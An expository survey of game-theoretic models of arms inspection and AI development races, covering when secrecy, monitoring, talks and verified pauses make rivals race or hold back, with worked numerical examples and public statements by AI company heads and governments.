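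- If the small power refuses inspection, its weapons cannot influence the decision to attack and only reduce the damage. When the chance of an attack is 50%, they save 2 on average, and a one-in-two chance of having them is worth 1, exactly what it costs. When the chance is lower, the small power does not invest.

With inspection, every small power in the example tries to arm. Without it, the small power may invest only some of the time, provided that the chance of an attack would fall below 50% if it always invested. It can invest less often because the big power's uncertainty already deters some opportunists, which makes refusing inspection a substitute for weapons.

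In the model, an armed small power that reveals its weapons to deter the remaining opportunists may provoke the attack it hoped to prevent. A few small powers are of a dangerous type that might share weapons with terrorists, and a state that reveals its weapons may be mistaken for one of them.

Secrecy can hurt opportunists and the small power, but never hawks or doves, who would act the same way whatever inspectors found. Opportunists lose information, and secrecy is better for all of them only if weapons are expensive enough for the uncertainty to prevent a good deal of arming. The small power may be worse off because some opportunists will attack it even though it is armed. In one equilibrium, an opportunist that wants to know more can send a tough message to demand inspections, but this makes the small power more likely to arm.

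Baliga and Sjöström also use Iraq as an example. They cite an account in which Saddam refused to remove all doubt about his weapons because he thought that doing so would embolden his enemies to attack. Coe and Vaynman reject the related view that he wanted to deter Iran, citing research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for it. The disagreement matters for the design of inspections. A method that revealed only whether Iraq had weapons would have solved the problem if Saddam feared that inspectors would expose his movements and guards. But if he feared that his enemies would learn that Iraq was unarmed, the same method would have revealed what he wanted to hide, and he would also have needed a credible promise that nobody would attack an unarmed Iraq.

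### Expected peace talks and secret arming

Talks can have a similar side effect. In the model with Hawk and Dove messages, players talk before deciding whether to arm. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) instead models two rivals who arm in secret and then try to settle a dispute, so the prospect of talks can influence whether they arm.

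Suppose two rivals dispute something worth 1, and war would destroy a fifth of it. Arming costs 0.16. An armed rival beats an unarmed one nine times in ten, and equally strong rivals have even odds. In the best equilibrium without talks, each rival arms 60% of the time, and they fight only if both are armed, which happens 36% of the time.

Now suppose that talks allow two armed rivals to settle one time in ten. If arming stayed at 60%, the chance of war would fall to about 32%. But talks also make arming less dangerous. In equilibrium a rival must be indifferent between arming and not arming, which in this example requires an armed player to have a 60% chance of having to fight. Arming therefore rises to 67%, and the chance of war rises to 40%, higher than without talks, even though any given dispute is less likely to end in war.

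The main theorem applies only when the cost of arming is neither too low nor too high, which with these numbers means between about 0.15 and 0.17. The example therefore shows a possible effect of talks but isn't evidence of how they usually turn out.

Meirowitz and colleagues show that the best mediation makes settlement more likely without the extra arming that direct talks cause, even though the mediator cannot spy or enforce a settlement. The rivals privately report their strength to the mediator, who then proposes terms. By sometimes keeping an armed rival from learning that the other is weak, the mediator can persuade it to accept less. This reduces the reward for pretending to be strong, and so the reward for arming. Coe and Vaynman suggest a similar arrangement for inspection, in which a third party would see everything but report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would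 have to trust the third party to report violations and to keep spies out of its inspection teams.

### Racing against a known rival

In the models so far, the danger is war. A race to develop a powerful technology may also cause an accident that harms everyone, and more information can increase that danger too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI.

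Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to a rival, where *e* is the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

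With two teams, the level of safety depends on what they know:

| What the teams know | Level of safety (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | *μ*/(2*e*) for both |
| Only their own capability, *x* | *x*/(1 + *e*) for each |
| Both capabilities | Gap between them divided by *e*, for the leader |

Let *μ* be 2 and *e* be 1, and suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9. If both capabilities are public and the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, its score is 0.5. The other team can then win by choosing a safety just below 0.4, and it will, because it gets nothing if it loses. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.1, so the chance of a disaster is 90%. If each team knew only its own capability, the leader would choose a safety of 0.5 and the chance of a disaster would be 50%.

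Public knowledge helps when the teams are far apart. If their capabilities are 1.8 and 0.6, the leader can afford complete safety, because the other team cannot catch up by taking risks. A leader that knew only its own capability would choose a safety of 0.9. The overall effect depends on how often races are close. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these average chances of disaster for two teams:

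| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | No information | Own capability only | Both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowing the rival's capability increases the danger in the first three rows. It reduces the danger in the last row, where enmity is moderate and differences in capability matter less than risk-taking. Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but it is hardly practical as a policy because teams learn about their own capability as they work.

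In this model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed that assumption. If the two scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first team wins with probability

*e*<sup>*mk*₁</sup>/(*e*<sup>*mk*₁</sup> + *e*<sup>*mk*₂</sup>),

where *e* is here the base of natural logarithms and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 0, the winner is random, and when *m* is infinite, the result is Armstrong and colleagues' model.

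Decisiveness matters most when the teams are close. Two rivals who know that they are equally capable choose a safety of 2 divided by *m* and by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, this gives:

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Safety chosen by equal rivals | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1.0 | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 0.5 | 50% |
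| 10 | 73% | 0.2 | 80% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.1 | 90% |

When luck plays a large part, cutting safety gains a team little, so even equal rivals have no reason to do it. Public knowledge then still makes teams that are far apart compete less hard, but it loses most of its disadvantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore confirm the earlier result for very decisive races between bitter rivals and reverse it for less decisive ones. In their main example, with *μ* at 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous only when *m* is above 6. When *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time. For the same values, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put both risks at about 49% when the better score always wins, so the ranking matters little in that case.

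In both models, a team that knows nothing about anyone's capability takes no more risk than one that knows only its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous if the losing team's carelessness can cause a disaster too.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the effect of secrecy. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information would probably have slowed this race. But the example supports the model only loosely, because it concerns the number of missiles rather than the safety of a new technology.

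It is hard to say how decisive a race in AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness rises as developers become more certain about what remains to be done. While estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb still ranged from one pound to 44 tons, American scientists were publishing important results. Once the range had narrowed, secrecy and spending increased. If AI follows the same course, public knowledge of capabilities would become more dangerous as the race neared its end.

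### How long a verified pause can last

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026), when rivals agree to pause AI development and inspect each other, the pause needs more inspection over time, even if everyone complies.

The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If the leader stopped and the follower continued, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, because most of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, and fewer of these remain to be used as the gap closes. During a mutual pause the gap stays the same, but both sides continue to install chips, and computing power doubles every six months. A follower that broke the agreement later would therefore have more computing power and would catch up sooner.

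Monitoring has to discover a violation while the leader still has time to respond. In Gan's game, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each side, a race 1, and a violation that goes unanswered 3.2 to the violator. If inspectors make discoveries at an average rate of *m* a month, where *m* now stands for monitoring, they catch a violator within *w* months with probability 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. Violating the agreement does not pay if

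*m* ≥ ln((3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1))/*w*, or about 0.383/*w*.

Each side gains 1.5 from the pause, so it will not pay more than that for monitoring. With a cost of 27 per unit of *m*, the most either side will accept is about 0.056. The two limits meet when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up:

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed | Can the agreement hold? |
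|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement can hold until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can never begin. Committing both sides to equal, verified safety research makes the pause more valuable and, at the original monitoring cost, extends the limit from month 18.9 to month 25.5. Similar rivals have less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost.

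Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. With the much higher risks of catastrophe in the scenario behind the model, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The game also treats any violation that overtakes the paused leader as decisive, although in the same scenario the leader could restart on schedule and still reach the final milestone first. The minimum monitoring is only enough to make cheating unprofitable, and if a follower cheated anyway, there would be about a 68% chance of not detecting it in time.

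The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates because it depends mainly on growing computing power. In this model, an agreement that also froze the number of chips would keep the limit from getting closer. The limit could arrive earlier under Coe and Vaynman's security condition, because Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it exposes. In the table, the monitoring needed doubles in two years, and a state might refuse the access this requires long before monitoring used too many resources.

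Gan's calculation also assumes that both sides know how far apart they are. Leading AI laboratories have unreleased models stronger than their public ones, so public performance is a poor guide to capability. Suppose that a follower with the leader's computing power appears to be six months behind, but an unreleased model puts it only three months behind. It would then catch up in 2.6 months instead of 4.4, according to Gan's formula. An agreement needs a window of about 3.4 months at half the original cost of monitoring, so the leader would accept an agreement that seemed enforceable but was not.

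*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concentrates on monitoring chips. Inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Other methods would expose less, like the sensor proposed for the INF Treaty. For example, chips could report their approximate location, or inspectors could restrict the flow of data between groups of chips so that the chips could still run an AI system but could not efficiently train a large one together. Most of the methods in the paper needed years of further research.

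Counting chips would not reveal how capable a laboratory's existing models are. To measure this, Scher and Thiergart consider running agreed tests in a protected part of a chip, where neither side could see the other's sensitive data. Such tests cover only the models that a laboratory submits, so inspectors would need other evidence, such as staff interviews, to find any it had withheld.

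## Whether rival AI developers would prefer a mutual slowdown

Inspection and reassurance can slow an AI race only if enough developers would stop once they knew that their rivals had stopped. Models of the race differ on whether developers would do so, mostly because they account for the technology's danger differently. Most concern either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, or superintelligence, which would far surpass people at that work.

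### Relative power or survival

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe the race between two countries as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's payoff is

*m*<sub>own</sub> − *ψm*<sub>rival</sub>,

where *m* is capability and *ψ* is the strength of the rivalry. Safety work slows a country down, so each does better by neglecting it, whatever the other does. The payoff has no term for a disaster. Catalini and colleagues treat strategic defeat as an immediate danger and loss of control over AI as a later one, and a country that ignores the later danger has no reason to stop because of it.

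Even without a disaster, the formula does not always give a prisoner's dilemma. If racing adds 1 to a country's capability and pausing adds nothing, mutual racing is worth 1 − *ψ* to each country and mutual restraint is worth 0. Both countries prefer mutual restraint only if *ψ* is above 1, that is, if each minds its rival's progress more than it values its own. If *ψ* is 0.5, both prefer mutual racing, and the game is Deadlock.

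In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) attribute a prisoner's dilemma to the advocates of racing, whom they oppose. In their table, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3 and restraint alone 0. A fairly small change, giving racing alone a more than one-in-four chance of a catastrophe worth 0, would make mutual restraint the better result.

Advocates of racing to build superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that these assumptions lead to a stag hunt, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. If the assumptions hold, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that could defeat a superpower's army could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control, and the few people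 in charge of the system could overthrow their own government. A state that cares most about survival should therefore prefer mutual restraint even to a race it expects to win.

Katzke and Futerman use example payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. (Their table matches these payoffs only if each cell lists the column player's payoff first.) With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is more than one in nine, or about 11%. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work.

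Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples requires much more trust. In this example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers both outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would also hold back. This is also a stag hunt, because the United States would prefer to hold back if it were certain that China would. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument cannot establish whether the required trust is closer to 11% or to 90%.

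### The boundary between racing and pausing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model in which the size of the danger determines the game. Two states each choose to race or pause, and a safe win is worth 1. Four variables determine the rest:

- **Capability gap (*Δ*).** This is how far the leading state is ahead.
- **Winner's advantage (*W*).** A state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *W*.
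- **Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (*C*).** If the winner loses control, both states get −*C*.
- **Technological uncertainty (*σ*).** The higher this is, the less a lead in capability matters.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*Δ*/*σ*</sup>). Racing adds the equivalent of 0.15 to a state's capability, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. Roussel and colleagues base that 15% on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still win, and it has no risk of losing control if it does.

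Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e<sup>−0.15/*σ*</sup>)*q* − 1,

and the best reply to a rival that races if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e<sup>0.15/*σ*</sup> − 1)*q* − 1.

For two equally capable states, with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, the two boundaries are about 1.6 and 8.9. The table shows one point below both, one between them and one above both:

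| Cost (*C*) | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pausing is always better |

Between the boundaries, the confidence a state needs that its rival will pause falls from 79% when *C* is 2 to 48% when *C* is 3 and 20% when *C* is 5. Doubling *σ* lowers the boundaries to 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed then has less effect on who wins. Reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9.

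A large capability gap can lead one state to pause while the other races. Suppose *C* is 3 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, twice the advantage that racing brings. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. The follower has only a 5% chance of winning if it pauses too, but an 18% chance if it races, so it races. It would join the pause only if *C* were at least 3.9.

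The model probably makes a moratorium look too attractive. Mutual pausing is worth 0.5 because each state keeps an even chance of winning a perfectly safe race. That resembles slow and careful development more than a ban. If a moratorium instead left both states without superintelligence, and they valued this no more than a safe defeat, the boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt would rise from 1.6 to 5.7. Most governments would presumably prefer the status quo to defeat, which would put the boundary between the two figures.

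### How far off AGI is

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use a simpler model, in which two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The country that develops AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both also pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Accelerating therefore gains a country

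*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*),

before the cost of the danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *g* is larger than *c*, and in a stag hunt if it is smaller. In the stag hunt, the trust needed for restraint works out at *g*/*c*. With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at 0.25, *g* is 2. If *c* is 3, a country must be 67% sure of its rival, and if *c* is 10, only 20% sure.

In this model, however, a country does not gain from restraint when its rival accelerates, no matter how large the danger is, because the rival has already exposed both countries to all of it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country can gain from restraint in that case because it may still win and avert the disaster.

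Abraham and colleagues then add time. Let *p* be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given period, and let *v* be the extra return that a country earns in the meantime by accelerating alone. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

*v* < (*c* − *g*)(1 − *p*)/*p*.

With *c* at 3 and *g* at 2, *v* can be as high as 1 if AGI has an even chance of arriving in each period. If the chance is only 10%, *v* must be below 0.11. Countries that think AGI is far off will therefore decide mainly on ordinary returns, which probably favour acceleration because AI companies sell what they develop along the way. If ordinary returns favoured restraint instead, a distant AGI would make a slowdown easier, even if *g* were larger than *c*.

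A bleaker result appears in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where a larger catastrophe does nothing to deter racing. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) restates the payoffs. The leader gets

(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and the follower gets

*SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

Here *V* is the value of AGI, *S* the follower's share, *π* the chance that the system is safe, *D* the damage if it is not, and *I* the leader's investment. *D* reduces the expected payoffs of leading and following equally, so it does not affect which is better. If *V* is 5, *S* is 0.2, *π* is 0.8, *D* is 20 and *I* is 1, leading is worth −1.8 and following −3.2. Each player therefore tries to lead, even though it expects a loss.

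The comparison assumes that somebody will deploy AGI. If neither player did, both would get 0, and in this example a player sure of its rival's restraint would not want to deploy alone. The result explains why fear of disaster cannot stop a race that everybody considers inevitable. But a voluntary pause could change what each side expects of the other, so the result does not support the paper's conclusion that such pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged.

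### A rival's estimate of the danger

In all these models, both sides agree on the danger and know that they agree. Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. both leave differing beliefs to future work. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, had already let players disagree about how expensive safety is, but each player knew exactly what the others believed, whereas real developers have to guess.

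A post of August 2026 on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows how much depends on the guess. Let *W* now be the value of winning, *D* the harm of a catastrophe and *q* the probability that a newly built superintelligence causes one. Mutual restraint is worth 0, and building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. Developers are therefore in a stag hunt if

*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

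If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the boundary is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the boundary is 1%. The harm of losing the race does not affect the boundary, but it does affect how much trust a developer needs. If losing is as bad as winning is good, and *D* is nine times *W*, the trust needed is (1 − *q*)/(9*q*):

| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Trust needed to hold back |
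|---|---|
| 5% | None is enough |
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

A developer's estimate of the danger is therefore part of its type. A developer that puts the danger at 5% behaves as an untrustworthy type, even if it doesn't want to harm anyone and has the same values as one that puts it at 20%.

Doubt about estimates can also spread, as doubt about the cost of arming does in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Suppose that estimates are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0% and 30%. The third of developers with estimates below 10% will race regardless. The others therefore have at most a 67% chance of meeting a rival that holds back, which is too low to persuade anyone with an estimate below 14% to do the same. If those developers race too, the chance falls to 52%, which is too low for anyone below 17.5%, and after three more steps everybody races. Yet two thirds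 of all developers would have held back if they had been sure that their rival would. If estimates ranged up to 50% instead, racing could stop spreading at an estimate of about 13%, and roughly three quarters of developers could hold back.

Unlike a taste for power, an estimate of AI's danger concerns a fact that is the same for both sides, so evidence can change their minds. A government that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to exaggerate the danger, but the rival can check an alarming result if it can repeat the experiment in its own laboratory.

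The ratio of *D* to *W* is harder to settle with evidence, and it may differ between people in the same country. A reader of the LessWrong post points out that superintelligence could let an individual leader live almost indefinitely. Such a leader might accept a risk that the public would not.

According to the post, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "probably non-negligible". The post concludes that cooperation should be possible given the company heads' own views. But if the chance is exactly 10% and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer holds back only if it is certain that its rival will too. The conclusion also assumes that the public statements reflect what the company heads believe.

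### What public statements reveal

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that when an interviewer asked Hassabis in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, he replied "I think so". At Davos that month, according to a World Economic Forum transcript, Amodei wished for five to ten years before AI matched human abilities, instead of the one or two he thought possible. He said developers could not slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology, and that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. He added that if the United States stopped selling AI chips to China, the competition would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out.

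Taken literally, Hassabis's answer expresses the preference that defines a stag hunt. Amodei's remarks suggest that he shares it, with high trust in Hassabis and low trust in China. But a developer gives up nothing by making such remarks, so an untrustworthy one could make them too. Suppose that 90% of trustworthy company heads would talk this way, and 70% of untrustworthy ones. Hearing such remarks should then raise a listener's trust only from 40% to 46%. Amodei's call to restrict chip sales is not much stronger evidence, because the restriction would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors whatever he intended to do next. Both companies went on developing AI, but this doesn't prove the two men insincere, since low trust in their rivals would also explain it.

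In September 2026 Amodei went further by advocating a slowdown in AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, report that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. Endorsing a policy is riskier than answering a hypothetical question because a government might adopt the policy. However, critics warned that intervention could mainly protect the leading companies' profits, and a company that expected this would support a slowdown even if it did not care about safety. A company's support would be more convincing if the terms let its competitors catch up.

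President Trump's remarks are harder to match to either game. In September he had called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". In early November, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. A president with stag hunt preferences could say this, but so could one who wanted to keep the American lead and would accept any rule that preserved it. Like the British railway memorandum of 1903, the remark does not cover the case in which both sides hold back, which is where the two games differ.

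Later that month, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". This is somewhat more believable as a statement of American policy, because a president trying to lull China into restraint would have had reason to sound more accommodating. But he may also have been warning other governments not to regulate American companies.

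The Chinese evidence comes from a November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warned that an intelligence explosion, a rapid process in which AI systems build ever better successors, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

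The essay is probably better evidence of belief than a remark to foreign reporters. Party officials read *Qiushi* for guidance, so a government that wanted to frighten only Americans would risk slowing its own programme by publishing such a warning there. Still, one essay may represent a faction or a passing debate, and a state that is behind gains time if it can persuade the leading state to pause. A government may also believe in the danger and still be unwilling to stop. In the table above, a government that put the chance of catastrophe at 20% would still race unless it thought there was at least a 44% chance that its rival would hold back.

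## Stopping an AI race when each side learns late that the other has stopped

Developers who would all prefer a pause still have to stop before they can be sure the others have stopped. In most of the monitoring models so far, inspectors look for cheating. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh instead ask how quickly a firm must learn that its rival has stopped. They find that firms that trust each other need very little of this information, but when trust is low, faster news can remove the only way the firms could have stopped.

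### Where the race ends if both firms can see

Two firms develop the same dangerous technology at the same speed, and each may stop permanently. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. At some unknown level of the technology, a disaster ends both firms' profits. The more advanced firm would reach that level first, so the danger lasts until both have stopped. After that, they keep earning from what they have built.

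In the simplest version, a firm's profit is

e<sup>*αx* − *βy*</sup>,

where *x* is the time the firm has spent on development and *y* is the time its rival has spent. Its own progress raises its profit at the rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate *β*. The hazard, *λ*, is the rate at which disaster strikes while either firm is still pushing the technology forward.

Suppose *α* is 0.5 a year, *β* is 0.25, and the hazard *λ* starts at 0.1 a year and grows by 49% each year. A firm whose rival has already stopped gains *α* by continuing but risks losing everything at the rate *λ*, so it stops when *λ* reaches 0.5, after 4.0 years.

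Both firms can work out that if one of them stopped before 4.0 years, the other would carry on alone and get ahead, so until then they are in something like a prisoner's dilemma. After that they are in a stag hunt, because each would stop if the other did. Mutual arming is an equilibrium in the simultaneous stag hunt, but endless racing is not one here, because a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and stop at once.

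The race thus ends at a definite point, but by then there is a 63% chance that disaster has already struck. The firms would do best to stop together earlier, after 2.3 years, when that chance is 31%, because joint progress raises each firm's profit by only *α* − *β*, or 0.25 a year. They cannot stop then because neither would stop if the other did.

With other profit formulas, the two firms may stop at different times. But in every equilibrium, the leading firm goes at least as far as a monopolist would, and no further than a firm that always wrongly believes its equally advanced rival is about to stop.

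### The slowest news that rules out an endless race

Suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. News arrives at the rate *ω*, so the average delay is 1/*ω*. The news is always true, but a firm that has heard nothing does not know whether its rival has stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh apply this to a race that has already passed the point where both firms would like to stop, with a constant hazard above *α*. Their example has a discount rate *r* of 0.1, *λ* of 1, *α* of 0.5 and *β* of 0.25. If these are yearly rates, a race lasts one year on average before disaster strikes. (The numbers break a condition stated in the paper, that *r* be larger than *α* − *β*. This seems harmless, since all the payoffs stay finite.)

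The payoffs below are in years of a firm's current profit:

| Course of events | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 1/*r* | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1/(*r* + *λ* − *α* + *β*) | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | 1/(*r* + *λ* + *β*) | 0.74 |
| The firm stops and its rival stops on hearing of it | (1 + *ω*/*r*)/(*r* + *λ* + *β* + *ω*) | Depends on *ω* |

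In the last row, the firm's profit shrinks at the rate *β* while the rival advances, and the danger continues. When the news arrives, the rival stops, and the firm's remaining profit is safe. Stopping first is at least as good as racing forever if the value in the last row is at least the value in the second, or

(*r* + *ω*)(*r* + *λ* − *α* + *β*) ≥ *r*(*r* + *λ* + *β* + *ω*).

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

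*ω* ≥ *rα*/(*λ* − *α* + *β*).

In the example this minimum news rate is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15. If news is slower, racing forever is an equilibrium. Each firm expects its rival to race until it hears of a stop, and news of the firm's own stop would probably reach the rival too late to justify the lost growth. Neither firm stops, so no news is ever sent and disaster is certain. Even with slow news, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms stop at the same moment.

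The minimum news rate is very low, at 1/15. The news then takes 15 years to arrive on average, while the race lasts one year on average, so the chance that the news arrives before the disaster is only one in 16. Stopping first is still worth it because a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race. Less patient firms need faster news. If *r* were 0.3, the average delay could be at most five years. A lower hazard also requires faster news. If *λ* were 0.6, the average delay could be at most seven years.

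When news is faster than the minimum, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopped, but each would rather stop second. With an average delay of one year, a firm that stops first has an expected payoff of 4.7, while one that keeps racing until it hears that its rival has stopped can expect 6.9. With a delay of one month, the figures are 9.1 and 9.6. Every month both keep racing lowers each firm's payoff by about 0.6, so neither has much reason to hold out for long to gain 0.5. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with fast enough news, the expected overrun shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

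### Stopping first and stopping together

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival will stop once it hears the news. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a type of firm that never stops, which they call "crazy". The label is stronger than necessary, because a rational firm that estimated the hazard to be below *α* would behave the same way. Let *p* be each firm's trust in its rival.

Trustworthy firms can now end the race in two ways. One is for a firm to stop first, without knowing whether its rival has stopped, and hope that the news gets through. If *F* is the value of stopping first against a trustworthy rival, this is worthwhile in the example when

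*pF* + 0.74(1 − *p*) ≥ 1.18.

Faster news raises *F*, so it lowers the trust that a firm needs.

The other way is for both firms to stop at an agreed moment. A firm that expects this is tempted to wait and verify, that is, to keep racing until it hears that its rival really has stopped. If *W* is the value of waiting when the rival has stopped, the firm gives up 10 − *W* by waiting for a trustworthy rival. Against a rival that never stops, it gains 1.18 − 0.74, or 0.44, by not having stopped alone. It keeps to the agreed moment if

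*p*(10 − *W*) ≥ 0.44(1 − *p*).

Faster news raises *W*, because a firm that waits spends less time in danger before it learns that the other has stopped. This makes waiting more attractive, so stopping together requires more trust.

Fudenberg and Koh divide trust into three zones. When trust is too low for the firms to stop either together or first, both race forever in every equilibrium. When it is high enough for stopping together but not for stopping first, they may stop at once or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other. When it is high enough for stopping first, the race has some chance of ending in every equilibrium.

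### Faster news at 8% trust

In the paper's main example the odds that a rival is trustworthy are 0.09, which is a trust of 8.3%. The table follows from the formulas above:

| Average delay | News rate (*ω*) | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | What happens at 8.3% trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.25 | 6.9% | 30% | Both stop together or both race forever |
| 2.5 years | 0.4 | 8.0% | 21% | Both stop together or both race forever |
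| 2 years | 0.5 | 8.7% | 17% | Both race forever |
| 1 year | 1 | 12% | 11% | Both race forever |
| 6 months | 2 | 18% | 7.9% | A stop is possible in every equilibrium |

When news that a rival has stopped arrives at a rate of 0.4, a firm that waits loses 5.0 if its rival is trustworthy. The chance of that is 8.3%, so the expected loss from waiting is 0.41. This exceeds the expected gain from not stopping alone, which is 0.40, so the firm stops at the agreed moment. At a rate of 0.5, waiting loses only 4.5 if the rival is trustworthy, the expected loss falls to 0.38, and the firm waits. Its rival reasons the same way, so neither stops.

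Stopping together fails once the news rate rises to about 0.43, or an average delay of 2.3 years. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only at a rate of about 1.79, or a delay of just under seven months. Between these rates, better monitoring has removed one way of ending the race without yet providing the other. Firms would pass through this range if monitoring improved gradually, but not if it was fast enough from the start. Firms with trust above about 12% would also avoid it, because for them stopping first becomes worthwhile before stopping together fails.

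The recovery at 1.79 is also a weak result, because Fudenberg and Koh prove only an upper limit on the chance that two trustworthy firms both race forever. That limit is 90% at a news rate of 2 and 30% even with instant news, though the true chance may be much lower. With instant news, however, the only equilibria that guarantee a stop are those in which one firm goes first and the other follows, so the firms would need some way to decide which goes first.

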